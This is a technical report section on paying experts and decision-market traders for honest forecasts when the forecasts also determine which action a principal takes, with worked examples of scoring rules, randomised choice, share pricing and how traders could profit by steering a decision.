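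Suppose the firm sells whole shares, the first at 0.25 and each later one at 0.5 more than the one before. The expert thinks the best campaign will earn 3 on average, so each share is worth 3 to the expert. The sixth share costs 2.75 and the seventh costs 3.25, so the expert buys six, for a total of 9. The firm learns from this that the expert's estimate is between 2.75 and 3.25.

If the firm instead sells shares in arbitrarily small fractions, and the price after q shares is q/2, the expert stops when q/2 equals the estimated mean. The purchase then reveals the estimate exactly. An expert with an estimate of m buys 2m shares for m², and so receives

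2m × y − m²,

which is the score above. Reporting a mean is therefore equivalent to naming the price at which to stop buying. The table shows the choices of an expert who believes that campaign A will earn 3 on average and campaign B will earn 2.

| Recommendation | Reported mean | Shares | Cost | Expected value of shares | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| A | 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
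| A | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 3 |

If the firm pays $100 per unit of score and measures profit in units of $100,000, one share is 0.1% of the profit. An honest expert pays $900 for six shares, or 0.6%, of the profit from A, and the expected value of this stake is $1,800. If A earns only $100,000, the stake pays $600 and the expert loses $300. The firm could cover this loss with a fixed fee.

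Other price lists correspond to other proper payments. Let T(m) now be the pay that an honest expert expects from an action with mean m. T must be convex and must never fall, and the payment is

T(m) + T′(m)(y − m).

The number of shares is T′(m), the slope of the curve. This is the earlier tangent construction, with expected utility in place of the probability of success. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* contains the underlying theorem, which covers any payment whose expected value changes linearly with what the expert privately knows. The success bonus is a gift of k shares, and a gift of shares has the same effect here.

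As with the payment formula under the max rule, the price list has to be the same for every action.

### Why the expert may not bet against the project

In an ordinary market, a trader who expects a price to fall can sell short, which amounts to holding a negative number of shares. A principal who follows the expert's recommendation cannot allow this. An expert with −2 shares gains 2 for every unit of utility the principal loses, and so wants the principal to take the worst action available. The price doesn't change this incentive, because it is the same whichever action the expert recommends. The score 2my − m² causes the same problem when the mean is negative, since a report of m = −3 gives the expert −6 shares.

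Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the ban to groups of experts, as long as the other experts' reports do not rule out any view a given expert might hold.

The drawback of the ban is that the firm cannot pay more for bad news than for good. Suppose everyone expects the best campaign to earn 3, and an expert discovers that none will earn more than 0.5 on average. That discovery could save the firm from a large investment, but the expert expects to earn only 0.25 for reporting it, compared with 9 for confirming what everyone believed. The expert still has no reason to lie, since an expert who claimed a mean of 3 would expect to lose 6.

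Pay also doesn't depend on how much the advice changes the decision. An expert who shows that an overlooked campaign will earn 3 expects the same pay as one who confirms that the firm's favorite will earn 3. To reward useful experts more, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting the fee or the number of shares in advance, based on how much the principal would pay for the expert's information.

### Asking only for a recommendation

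Not every principal ranks actions by expected utility. Chen and colleagues ask which preferences allow a principal to elicit the best action by following a single expert's recommendation. The expert also forecasts the result, but the payment need not make that forecast strictly honest. They find that a suitable payment exists exactly when the preferences have a convex weak utility representation. This is a convex function of the outcome probabilities that is higher for one distribution than for another whenever the principal strictly prefers it. (The result assumes at least two actions and a technical condition at the edges, where some outcomes have probability 0.)

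If such a function exists, the principal can use it as T and compute the payments from its tangents. An honest expert then expects higher pay from any action the principal strictly prefers. Convexity is necessary because, under any payment rule, the expert's highest possible expected pay is a convex function of the probabilities.

A firm that maximises expected profit qualifies, since expected profit is linear in the probabilities and therefore convex. It can offer the expert a percentage of the profit and ask which campaign to run. Some principals who dislike risk also qualify. Suppose a firm ranks campaigns by mean profit minus half the variance. Mixing two distributions never reduces the variance below the average of their variances, so this measure is convex. The firm can pay

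y − y²/2 + (2my − m²)/2,

which gives an honest expert an expected payment equal to the measure itself. A campaign that earns 1 for certain is worth 1 to the expert. One with an even chance of earning 0 or 2.4 is worth 1.2 − 0.72 = 0.48, so the expert recommends the safer campaign, as the firm would want.

A principal who strictly prefers a random mixture to every single action does not qualify. Suppose a council has one grant to give to either of two equally deserving towns, and thinks it fairer to toss a coin than to choose. Because the expert's best expected pay is convex, the expert can earn no more by recommending the coin toss than the average of what they could earn by naming each town. They would do at least as well by naming whichever town earns them more, so no contract can make them strictly prefer to recommend the coin toss.

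### Writing down and measuring the utility

All these contracts require the principal to state how much each outcome is worth and to measure what happened. The expert doesn't have to know the principal's preferences, but will pursue whatever the contract rewards. Suppose campaign A earns 3 but does 2 units of damage to the firm's reputation, while campaign B earns 2 and does no damage. If the contract counts only profit, the expert expects a payment of 9 from A and 4 from B and recommends A, although A is worth 1 to the firm and B is worth 2. Della Penna connects paid advice to older work in economics on performance measures, which predicts that people will pursue the measure instead of the goal behind it.

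The utility is especially hard to state when an action has several kinds of effect. Della Penna's example is a client who wants to move a computer system to a new platform and cares about completion time, reliability, security, reversibility and cost. To pay an adviser in shares, the client would have to decide how many days of delay are as bad as one security fault. *Joint Scoring Rules* avoids this step by making forecasters compete.

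Random measurement errors matter less, because pay is linear in y and errors that average zero for every action leave the expert's expected pay unchanged. An error that raises every action's measured utility by the same amount doesn't change which action the expert prefers, though it raises the reported mean. The principal has to worry about errors that favor one action over another, such as accounts that miss damage to the firm's reputation.

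The expert must also have no influence over how the result is measured. An expert with six shares gains 6 for every unit by which the recorded result exceeds the true one. If whoever judges the project relies on the expert's own report, the expert can profit by making the result sound better than it was. Higher pay doesn't help, because it multiplies the gain from distorting the measurement as well as the gain from honest advice. Della Penna proves that larger stakes can outweigh an adviser's outside interest in the decision, but cannot offset the adviser's influence over the evaluation. For the client with the computer system, Della Penna suggests using evidence that the adviser does not produce, such as hidden tests, records of how the system ran, and later audits.

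## Getting honest forecasts for every action: randomising the choice

Under the contracts described so far, the expert has no reason to forecast honestly for campaigns the firm doesn't run, and no payment can change that if the report alone determines which campaign runs. A firm that needs those forecasts can get them by giving every campaign some chance of running, however small. A decision rule that always does this is said to have full support.

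### Dividing the score by the chance

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) showed how to turn any strictly proper scoring rule into a payment that rewards honesty about every action. The principal reads the forecasts, gives each action a positive chance and draws one at random. The principal then scores the forecast for that action and divides the score by the action's chance.

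Let action i have a true probability of success qᵢ, a reported probability pᵢ and a chance dᵢ of being taken. If the principal takes it, the expert receives f(pᵢ)/dᵢ after a success and g(pᵢ)/dᵢ after a failure. Adding up over all the actions, the expert expects

Σ dᵢ [qᵢ f(pᵢ)/dᵢ + (1 − qᵢ) g(pᵢ)/dᵢ]

= Σ (dᵢ/dᵢ) [qᵢ f(pᵢ) + (1 − qᵢ) g(pᵢ)]

= Σ [qᵢ f(pᵢ) + (1 − qᵢ) g(pᵢ)].

The chances of taking each action cancel, so the expert's expected payment is the same as if the principal took every action and paid a score for each. Each score depends on only one forecast, and its expected value is highest when that forecast is honest. The chances cancel however the principal lets them depend on the reports, so the expert gains nothing by trying to steer the choice, even under a symmetric rule.

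Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will neglect the rest. Dividing each grade by the chance of grading that question gives every student the same expected mark as full grading would.

Bob believes that campaign A has a 0.6 chance of success and campaign B a 0.3 chance. Under the max rule and the quadratic score, he steered the firm to B. Now the firm runs the campaign with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. It divides Bob's score by 0.95 if it runs the first and by 0.05 if it runs the second, which multiplies the score by 20. The table shows what happens if Bob is honest.

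| Result | Chance | Quadratic score | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A runs and succeeds | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.884 |
| A runs and fails | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.674 |
| B runs and succeeds | 0.015 | 0.51 | 10.2 |
| B runs and fails | 0.035 | 0.91 | 18.2 |

Bob expects 0.76 from the first two rows and 0.79 from the last two, or 1.55 in total. If he reports 0.29 for A to make B the favorite, he still expects 0.79 from B, but his expected pay from A falls by 0.31² to 0.664. The firm would then run A only one time in twenty, but misstating A's probability lowers Bob's expected pay by as much as if the firm always ran A.

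Bob doesn't need to know the chances to work this out. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) point out in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that forecasters need only trust that every action has some chance of being chosen. The firm can even set the chances after reading the forecasts, as long as it uses the same chances for both the draw and the payment.

### Why no action can be left out

Chen and colleagues' main definition of strict properness requires this independence, so the expected pay for a given report must not depend on the chances the principal uses. This matters when other people's forecasts also influence the choice. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision rule can meet this definition only if it has full support. Full support is also enough, because the principal can divide the score by the chance of the chosen action.

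Every action must have some chance of being chosen, as the example of Ann and Bob showed. If campaign B has no chance of running, two experts who disagree only about B have the same best report.

A single expert's report can itself determine the chances, and this allows a narrow exception. Chen and Kash give an example in which the principal takes each action with a chance proportional to its forecast. With two actions, the expert receives

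- 2(p_A + p_B) − p_A² − p_B² after a success,
- −p_A² − p_B² after a failure,

whichever action the principal took. The chance of success is (p_A q_A + p_B q_B)/(p_A + p_B), so the expert expects

2(p_A q_A + p_B q_B) − p_A² − p_B² = q_A² + q_B² − (p_A − q_A)² − (p_B − q_B)².

A forecaster therefore maximises her expected payment only by reporting honestly on both actions, even though the principal never takes an action with a forecast of 0 if the other forecast is positive. Ann believes that A would succeed with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.45. Her expected payment is 0.5625 if she reports honestly. If she reports 0 for B instead, the firm always runs A and her expected payment falls to 0.36. The firm then never tests her forecast for B, but lowering that forecast also lowers her payment for a success.

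Such exceptions occur only at isolated reports or boundaries. For a single expert, Chen and colleagues prove that any report that rules out an action is close to another that gives every action a chance of being chosen. They doubt that the exception has much practical use. In the example, the firm can avoid only campaigns that the expert considers certain to fail. It still runs Ann's second choice 43% of the time, which lowers its chance of success from 0.6 to 0.536.

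### What randomising costs

The most obvious drawback is that the principal sometimes takes an action it believes to be worse. With Bob's beliefs and a 5% chance of running B, the firm's chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.585. If success is worth $100,000, the firm loses $1,500 on average. A firm might accept that loss to get the information, but a hospital could hardly give one patient in twenty the treatment it expected to do worse.

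The expert also has to believe that the principal will follow the random draw. Chen and colleagues give the example of a project manager who asks which of two developers is more likely to finish on time, and must then risk hiring the slower one. They call this "simply not credible behavior". If the draw picks B, the firm has reason to ignore it, because B is the worse campaign and choosing it multiplies the expert's score by 20.

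If Bob suspects that the firm will always run the favorite and only pretend to draw, he expects the ordinary quadratic score divided by 0.95, and he can again gain by steering the firm's choice. The firm can reduce this problem by starting from a scoring rule in which the expected score for an honest forecast rises with the probability of success, such as Othman and Sandholm's. Even if Bob doubts the draw, he then still has an incentive to recommend the best campaign and forecast it honestly, though not to forecast the others honestly. The firm could also have an outside party make the draw, with the chances written down beforehand.

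Dividing by small chances also makes pay erratic. At $1,000 per unit of score, Bob expects $1,550, but the standard deviation is about $3,370. Most of this variation comes from the part of the score that doesn't depend on accuracy. The firm could subtract 0.75 from the quadratic score before dividing and pay a fixed fee of 1.5 separately. This would reduce the standard deviation to about $840 without changing Bob's expected pay or incentives. But he would owe the firm $3,300 if B runs and succeeds, whereas he could never owe anything under the original version.

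Chen and colleagues prove that, under every strictly proper payment of this kind, the principal's worst-case loss grows without limit as the smallest chance given to any action shrinks. Wang and Pfeiffer show that the forecaster's possible loss grows too. In their example, the logarithmic rule pays a forecaster for improving on opening forecasts of 0.5 for each of two actions. The forecaster reports 0.88 for one action and 0.27 for the other. When the second action is taken and succeeds, the forecaster loses 12.4 units if that action had a 5% chance of being taken, and 62 units if it had a 1% chance. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could carry some of the risk.

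### Choosing the chances within a budget

Since the expert's expected pay doesn't depend on the chance of each action being chosen, the principal should make the best action as likely as its budget allows. Chen and colleagues call this rule approx-max. For each action, the principal finds the largest score it might have to pay before dividing by the action's chance. Dividing that score by the budget gives the smallest chance that keeps the actual payment within the budget. If these minimum chances add up to more than 1, the budget is too small. Otherwise the principal adds the remainder to the best action's chance.

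With Bob's forecasts and the quadratic rule at $1,000 per unit, the largest scores are $840 for A and $910 for B. If the firm can pay at most $20,000, it must choose A at least 4.2% of the time and B at least 4.55% of the time. The remaining 91.25% goes to A, so the firm chooses A 95.45% of the time. The next table repeats the calculation for other budgets, again assuming success is worth $100,000.

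| Largest payment the firm can afford | Chance of running B | Average loss from sometimes running B |
|---|---|---|
| $1,750 | 52% | $15,600 |
| $5,000 | 18.2% | $5,460 |
| $20,000 | 4.55% | $1,365 |
| $100,000 | 0.91% | $273 |

A budget below $1,750 is too small for any set of chances. At $1,750 the firm has nothing left over to give A, so it runs the worse campaign slightly more often than the better one. Bob expects $1,550 in every row.

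Paying the $1,500 fee separately, outside the division, also helps here because it lowers the largest score for B from $910 to $160. A firm that can afford $20,000 has $18,500 left after the fee, so it needs to run B only 0.86% of the time. But Bob would then owe about $26,000 if B ran and succeeded, which many experts could not pay. When an action's score can't be positive, the formula can give a minimum chance of 0, but the principal must still run that action with some positive chance.

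### Small randomisation without dividing

The following comparison is original to this report. With a single expert, the principal can randomise a little and leave the score undivided, provided that the honest expected score T rises with the probability of success. Suppose the firm runs the campaign with the highest forecast with chance 1 − ε, and otherwise picks one of the n campaigns at random, each equally likely. The expert expects

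Suppose the principal runs the campaign with the highest forecast with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks one of all n campaigns uniformly at random. The forecaster's expected score is then (1 − ε) × (expected score for the campaign with the highest forecast) + (ε/n) × (sum of the expected scores for all n campaigns).

An honest report maximises the first part, because a strictly proper rule with a rising T is quasi-strictly proper under the max rule. Only a report that is honest about every campaign maximises the second part, so for any positive ε it is the only optimal report. No payment is larger than the original scoring rule allows.

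Othman and Sandholm's rule gives experts a weak incentive to forecast inferior campaigns honestly. An expert who misstates the forecast for one by δ, without making it the favorite, loses only (ε/n)δ². Dividing the score by the chosen campaign's probability of selection raises this loss to δ². The table compares the two methods at $1,000 per unit of score for a 10-point error about the less likely of two campaigns.

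| Chance of running it | Cost of the error, undivided | Cost of the error, divided | Largest possible payment, undivided | Largest possible payment, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $0.50 | $10 | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| 0.01 | $0.10 | $10 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.001 | $0.01 | $10 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Making the undivided score 20 times as large would restore the $10 penalty in the first row, but it would also multiply the payments for the campaign that usually runs. Given Bob's beliefs, his expected pay would be $6,930, compared with $450 if the firm divided by the chance. Leaving the score undivided makes more sense when the expert already wants to be accurate and needs only a small reason not to lie.

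Othman and Sandholm remarked that a small amount of randomisation does not help, which is true of symmetric rules if the score is undivided. Under the quadratic rule with chances of 0.95 and 0.05, Bob expects a score of 0.762 if he is honest and 0.784 if he makes B the favorite by reporting 0.29 for A. More randomisation would stop Bob, but not every expert. Let a and b be the probabilities of the better and worse campaigns, and let x be the chance of running the one with the lower forecast. An expert who makes the worse campaign the favorite gains (1 − 2x)(a − b)(1 − a − b) but loses about x(a − b)² for the false report. If a + b is less than 1 and x is less than one half, the gain exceeds the loss whenever a and b are close enough together. Only a coin toss between the campaigns removes the problem for every belief.

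If T is rising, the remark is wrong about whether honesty is strictly best, but a one-cent penalty for a 10-point error is unlikely to change anyone's behavior.

### Uncertainty about the choice as a substitute

A principal can avoid deliberately taking bad actions if the expert is already unsure which action the principal will prefer. For example, the sealed document that earlier hid the firm's utility from the expert can also hide each campaign's cost. The firm then uses those costs to choose the campaign and compute the payment, as in the contract for a firm that wants a margin before switching.

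Suppose a success is worth $100,000. Ann believes the probability of success is 0.6 for A and 0.45 for B. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the campaigns cost the same and a 20% chance that A costs $30,000 more. The firm will run A if the costs are the same and B if A costs more. If she misstates B's probability by 10 points, she loses 0.01 when the firm runs B, or 0.002 on average. This incentive is small, as it is with undivided randomisation, but the firm always runs the campaign it prefers and has no random draw to ignore.

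The protection covers only actions that the expert thinks the principal might choose. If Ann gave B a 0.2 chance of success, she would know that the firm would run A even at the higher cost, so she would lose nothing by slightly misstating B's forecast.

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) uses a similar randomisation for experts who report a set of possible probabilities instead of a single one. For example, an expert might say that a campaign's chance of success is between 0.4 and 0.7. If the firm always used the midpoint, 0.55, reporting a range from 0.5 to 0.6 would lead to the same decision and payment. In the paper's solution, the firm randomly chooses the method that turns the set into a single probability. If every method in a suitable class has some chance of being chosen, the expert's only best option is to report the whole set honestly.

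Other experts' reports can also supply the uncertainty. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (York, Dahleh and Parkes, 2021) considers a lender who asks several members of a community how likely each borrower is to repay. They all report without seeing one another's forecasts. The lender combines the forecasts and lends to a borrower if the combined probability is above some threshold.

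Their first payment uses Winkler's rule, but only for loans that the lender makes. Each recommender's baseline is the lowest forecast that would get the borrower the loan, given the others' reports. Under Winkler's rule alone, an honest recommender's expected score would rise as the forecast fell from the baseline towards 0. With this payment, the lender makes no loan below the baseline and pays nothing, so the honest expected payment is flat up to the baseline and then rises. Honesty is strictly best if there is some chance that the others' forecasts are high enough to secure the loan even if the recommender forecasts 0, because the lender might then test any forecast the recommender gives.

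This payment no longer ensures honest reports if the lender can make only a limited number of loans, which is closer to the firm's choice of a single campaign. In York and colleagues' example with one loan and two borrowers, a recommender believes that the first will repay with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.85. The baselines, based on the others' reports, are 0.2 and 0.7. If the recommender reports honestly, the first borrower gets the loan and the recommender earns 0.07 on average. The recommender can raise this average to 0.17 by reporting 0 for the first borrower, so that the second gets the loan.

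For limited loans, they use a different payment, based on a standard auction method. Under this payment, the firm runs the campaign with the highest weighted average forecast and pays each expert an amount equal to their weight if it succeeds. Each expert also pays for any reduction their report causes in the others' combined forecast for the chosen campaign.

Suppose three experts each have a weight of one third, and one believes the probability of success is 0.6 for A and 0.45 for B. The other two contribute 0.30 to A's average and 0.40 to B's. If the first expert is honest, the averages are 0.50 and 0.55, so the firm runs B and the expert expects 0.45/3 = 0.15. If the expert reports 0.9 for A, A's average rises to 0.60 and the firm runs A. The expert then expects 0.6/3 = 0.20 from the success payment but owes 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 for overriding the others, leaving 0.10 instead of 0.15.

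An expert who doesn't know what the others will say can't tell which errors would change the choice, and so has a reason to avoid them all. York and colleagues prove that honesty is strictly best if any combination of forecasts from the others is possible and each expert has less than half the weight, except that an expert can add the same amount to every forecast without changing the ranking or the payment. The firm can remove this exception by running a campaign only if its average forecast is at least some threshold, provided that each expert's weight is less than both the threshold and 1 minus the threshold.

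This is consistent with the theorem that every action needs a positive chance of being chosen. The firm's choice is fixed once all the reports are in, but each expert doesn't yet know which action the firm will choose when reporting. If the experts compare notes first, that uncertainty can disappear, and they may also agree to misreport. York and colleagues leave collusion to future work.

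## Pooling many forecasters in a decision market

In York and colleagues' setting, the experts all report at once, without seeing one another's forecasts. In a market, the forecasts are public, and each trader changes the current forecast and earns money if the change improves it. Companies use such markets to predict sales and product launches. But if the principal also uses the market's forecasts to choose an action, a trader can profit by getting the principal to take a worse one, even under payments that keep a single expert honest.

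### Paying for improvement

The economist Robin Hanson designed the standard way to share one scoring rule among many traders. The principal opens the market with its own forecast. Any trader may replace the current forecast, and later receives the new forecast's score minus the score of the one it replaced. Suppose a market on a single event uses the quadratic rule and opens at 0.5, and three traders act in turn.

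| Trader | Change in forecast | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Second | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.12 | −0.28 |
| Third | 0.8 to 0.75 | −0.0225 | 0.0775 |
| Total | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.1875 | −0.3125 |

The principal pays each trader a score and charges the next trader the same amount, so its net payment depends only on the opening and closing forecasts. A hundred traders therefore cost the principal no more than one trader who moves the forecast all the way from the opening value to the closing one. In this market the principal can never owe more than 0.25.

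A trader who acts once has the same reason to be honest as a lone expert, because the trader's report cannot change the previous forecast's score. Chen and colleagues point out that traders who act repeatedly may do better by misleading the others and correcting them later. The guarantee of honesty therefore applies only to each trade considered on its own.

In 1999 Hanson proposed using markets to choose among actions. The principal opens one market per action, and traders in campaign A's market forecast whether A would succeed if the firm ran it. When trading ends, the firm runs the campaign whose market has the highest price and pays the traders in that market according to the result. It voids the other markets, so nobody gains or loses in them. Hanson did not analyse the incentives this creates.

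### Why a rule that works for one expert fails

Consider the last trader before the close. Under Othman and Sandholm's payment, a lone expert who reports p for an action with true probability q expects q² − (q − p)². The trader receives the same amount but must give up what the previous forecast r would have earned, q² − (q − r)². The difference is

(q − r)² − (q − p)².

The q² term, which was the only one that made the expert prefer an action more likely to succeed, has cancelled. The remaining terms pay the trader for correcting the forecast of whichever action the firm takes, so the trader wants the firm to run the campaign whose price was furthest from its true probability of success.

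The ordinary quadratic rule leads to the same payments. After a failure, its score differs from that of Othman and Sandholm's rule by a constant, which cancels when the principal subtracts one score from another. Any success bonus cancels in the same way, so it cannot repair a market that pays traders for improvements. Ordinary prediction markets don't have this problem, because the traders' reports do not determine which event the principal scores.

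Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a company choosing between investing in solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader reports this honestly, the company invests in wind and voids the solar market, so the trader earns nothing for steering the company away from the worse investment.

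If the trader also claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company invests in solar, and its chance of a profit falls from 2/5 to 1/3. The trader expects to earn 2/9. (Their quadratic rule counts the errors for profit and for loss separately, so it pays twice the (1/3)² that the formula above gives.) The trader makes this money by learning that solar is a poor investment and then getting the company to invest in it. Lowering solar's price gives the trader the kind of negative stake that Oesterheld and Conitzer's contracts rule out.

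### Pushing up the worse action

A trader can also steer the decision by buying. In an example by Othman and Sandholm, the principal sells shares in each action. A share pays 1 if the principal takes that action and it succeeds, and the principal refunds the share if it takes another action. Pricing is linear, with the price equal to the number of shares sold so far. A trader's net payoff is half of Othman and Sandholm's payment, so the last trader expects half of the difference derived above.

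Action A succeeds with probability 0.80 and action B with probability 0.75. A's price is correct at 0.80, but B's price is only 0.20. If the last trader raises B to 0.75, the principal takes A and the trader earns nothing. If the trader keeps buying until B's price is just above 0.80, the principal takes B. The trader has then bought 0.6 shares at an average price of 0.50. Each is worth 0.75, so the expected profit is

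0.6 × (0.75 − 0.50) = 0.15.

The last few shares cost more than they are worth, but the earlier ones were cheap enough to make up for it.

Chen and Kash retell the example with a starting price of 0.30 for B but keep the profit of about 0.15, which is inconsistent with that price. From 0.30, the trader would make 0.10 under linear pricing and about 0.20 under the payment Chen and Kash use.

They also observe that the manipulation is safe for the trader, who gets a refund if somebody later lowers B's price and the principal takes A.

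### Why the false price survives

Suppose another trader with the same beliefs now arrives. B's price is slightly above 0.80 and should be 0.75. If the trader lowers it to 0.75, the principal will take A, which voids the market on B, so the correction earns nothing. The trader can't earn anything in the market on A either, because its price is already right. The trader therefore does equally well by leaving B's price uncorrected.

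The trader could still make a small expected profit, about 0.00125, by lowering B to 0.75 and A to slightly less, so that the principal still took B. The next informed trader could then raise A back to 0.80 and earn the same amount, because the principal would take A. The false price can therefore be corrected, but only after another false report that earns less than a hundredth as much as the first.

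The manipulator could have used the opposite method from the start, raising B only to 0.75 and lowering A to just below that. This would earn 0.151, slightly more, if nobody traded afterwards. But any later informed trader would profit by raising A to 0.80, and the manipulator would then lose about 0.001 on A and make nothing on B. The lie about wind power has the same weakness, since a later trader could raise wind's price from 0 to 2/5 and earn money when the company invested in wind. Overstating the worse action can still work after many later trades, but understating the better one works reliably only for the last trader.

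### Pricing rules that limit the harm

Othman and Sandholm proved that traders can manipulate every pricing rule under the max decision rule. Suppose that B's price starts below its true probability b, and that A's price is correct at a, slightly above b. A trader who pushes B's price up to a makes money on every share bought below b and loses money on those bought between b and a. As a gets closer to b, the loss shrinks towards zero while the profit on the shares bought below b stays the same. So under any pricing rule, overstating B's probability is profitable when the two actions' probabilities are close enough.

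The pricing rule affects how much worse B can be than the best action and still be profitable to promote. If B's price starts at 0, the trader breaks even when b equals the average price paid on the way up to a. With linear pricing, that average is a/2, so the trader profits from promoting B only if B is more than half as likely to succeed as the best action.

The logarithmic rule has no such limit, because it sells more and more cheap shares as the starting price approaches 0. Suppose A has a correct price of 0.5, while B succeeds with probability 0.1 and has a price of 0.0005. A trader who pushes B just above 0.5 expects to make

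0.1 ln(0.5/0.0005) + 0.9 ln(0.5/0.9995) ≈ 0.07.

The principal then takes an action that is one fifth as likely to succeed as the best action. If the starting price were low enough, the trader would profit even from causing the principal a larger loss.

Othman and Sandholm suggest two families of pricing rules that sell few shares at low prices and many at high ones. If the number of shares sold by the time the price reaches p is proportional to pⁿ, the average price on the way from 0 to a is na/(n + 1). A trader can then profit from promoting a worse action only if the best action is less than 1 + 1/n times as likely to succeed. If the number of shares is instead proportional to exp(p/k), the two probabilities of success must differ by less than k. In the example with 0.80 and 0.75, setting n = 15 or k = 0.05 removes the profit.

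Under these rules, traders earn almost nothing for correcting low forecasts. The table shows what a trader expects to earn by raising an action's price to its true value when the principal takes that action. Each share pays $1, and about 1,000 shares are outstanding when the price reaches $1.

| Shares sold at price p | Largest harm a trader would profit from | Reward for correcting 0.1 to 0.3 | Reward for correcting 0.7 to 0.9 |
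|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000p | Best action 2 times as likely to succeed | $20 | $20 |
| 1,000p⁹ | Best action 1.11 times as likely to succeed | $0.0006 | $24 |
| 1,000 exp((p − 1)/0.1) | Best action 10 points more likely to succeed | $0.05 | $22 |

These rules protect the principal well against manipulation among actions that the market already rates highly. But if an action with an excellent chance of success opens at a low price, and each trader knows only enough to raise the price a little, no trader has much reason to start raising it.

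### Scaling the payments

Dividing each payment by the chance that the action taken had of being chosen restores the incentive to be honest in a market too, provided that every action has some chance. In the example with 0.80 and 0.75, a trader who raises B from 0.20 to its true value now expects 0.15125, whichever action is the favorite. Pushing B just above 0.80 lowers the expected payment to 0.15. Most traders have to act before they know the chances, which depend on the closing prices, but this doesn't affect their incentives because the chances cancel out of the expected payment.

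Randomising without this scaling can make a market worse. If a principal takes each of two actions with a probability proportional to its forecast, Chen and Kash's payment can make honesty strictly best for a lone expert. But when they apply the same payment to a market with prices of 0.8 and 0.7, a trader who agrees with both prices does best by changing each to 0.75. This leaves the sum of the prices unchanged but lowers the sum of their squares from 1.13 to 1.125, so the trader collects 0.005 whatever happens. The prices no longer show which action is better, and a later trader with the same beliefs has no reason to restore them.

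Under scaled payments, traders can owe large sums if the principal takes an unlikely action. Wang and Pfeiffer avoid this by having traders buy securities. If the principal takes an action that had probability d of being chosen, each security on the outcome that follows pays 1/d. All other securities pay nothing, and traders get no refund for those on actions the principal did not take. Wang and Pfeiffer prove that this gives traders the same expected profit as scaled scoring. A trader who only buys can't lose more than the purchase price.

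The principal takes on the risk instead. In Wang and Pfeiffer's numerical example, a trader using the logarithmic rule moves the forecast for the first action from 0.5 to 0.88 and the forecast for the second from 0.5 to 0.27. To make the same forecasts with securities, the trader buys two on the first action's success and one on the second action's failure, paying 2.05 in total. The table gives the largest possible losses.

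| Chance of the second action | Trader, scoring | Principal, scoring | Trader, securities | Principal, securities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12.4 | 7.6 | 2.05 | 17.9 |
| 0.01 | 62.0 | 38.0 | 2.05 | 97.9 |

The principal can't calculate its largest loss in advance, because traders may buy any number of securities on an action that it then takes. Wang and Pfeiffer show that the principal can limit its loss by buying securities from the traders instead of selling to them, but then the traders carry the liability.

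Outside insurers could take on some of the principal's risk. A bundle containing one security on every outcome of an action is a bet that the principal will take that action. It costs 1 and pays 1/d if the principal takes the action, where d is the probability of that happening. Trading the bundle doesn't change the forecasts. An insurer who sells bundles on an unlikely action pays out if the principal takes it, which is when the principal most needs the money.

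### Remedies that keep the max rule

Chen and Kash suggest occasionally choosing a trader at random and paying for that trader's forecast without subtracting anything for the previous one. Suppose the market is stuck with both prices near 0.80, and the chosen trader knows that the true values are 0.80 for A and 0.75 for B. Under Othman and Sandholm's full payment, this trader expects 0.64 if the principal takes A and at most 0.5625 if it takes B, and so lowers B's price to make the principal take A.

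At $1,000 per unit, each offer costs the principal about $640, even if the trader only confirms prices that were already correct. Chen and Kash propose making one offer an hour or one a day, since the total cost grows in proportion to the number of offers. The chosen trader must also expect the report to settle the decision, and must not already hold so many shares in B that their value outweighs the new payment.

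Traders can also have reason to be honest if they trust that the closing prices will be right whatever anyone does now. They then see the action and the subtracted score as fixed, so any strictly proper rule rewards an honest forecast for the action they expect the principal to take. Chen and Kash recommend a quasi-strictly proper rule here because it might also work for traders without this trust. With two outcomes, though, Othman and Sandholm's rule has no advantage over the quadratic rule, since both make the same payments in a market.

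Trust in later traders gives a trader no reason to correct the prices of other actions, and the last trader has no one to rely on. Differences of opinion may help to change a false price. Chen and Kash imagine a trader who believes the probabilities for actions A and B are 0.79 and 0.74 but finds prices of 0.80 and 0.81, and so has a reason to change at least one price. Under linear pricing, however, a last trader with these beliefs would earn only 0.00005 by correcting both prices, and about 50 times as much by correcting B's price and lowering A's below it.

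*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) separates the traders' pay from the decision. The traders forecast a proxy, which is something the principal can observe for every action and that indicates how well the action would work. For example, the firm could show both campaigns to a test audience and ask traders to forecast the audience's response to each. Every market then pays out, so the firm can run the campaign with the better forecast without distorting anyone's incentives. The firm has to pay for the tests, and the forecasts help it choose only to the extent that the test audience's response predicts actual sales.

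### Experiments and simulations

In *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017) tested whether people find these manipulations. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and dropped nearly half of them for failing a test on the rules. Each participant traded for eight rounds in two markets that used the logarithmic rule. The markets concerned two urns of 100 balls, each with either 32 or 68 black balls, and participants knew how many black balls each urn held. A computer played the principal, whose goal was to draw a black ball.

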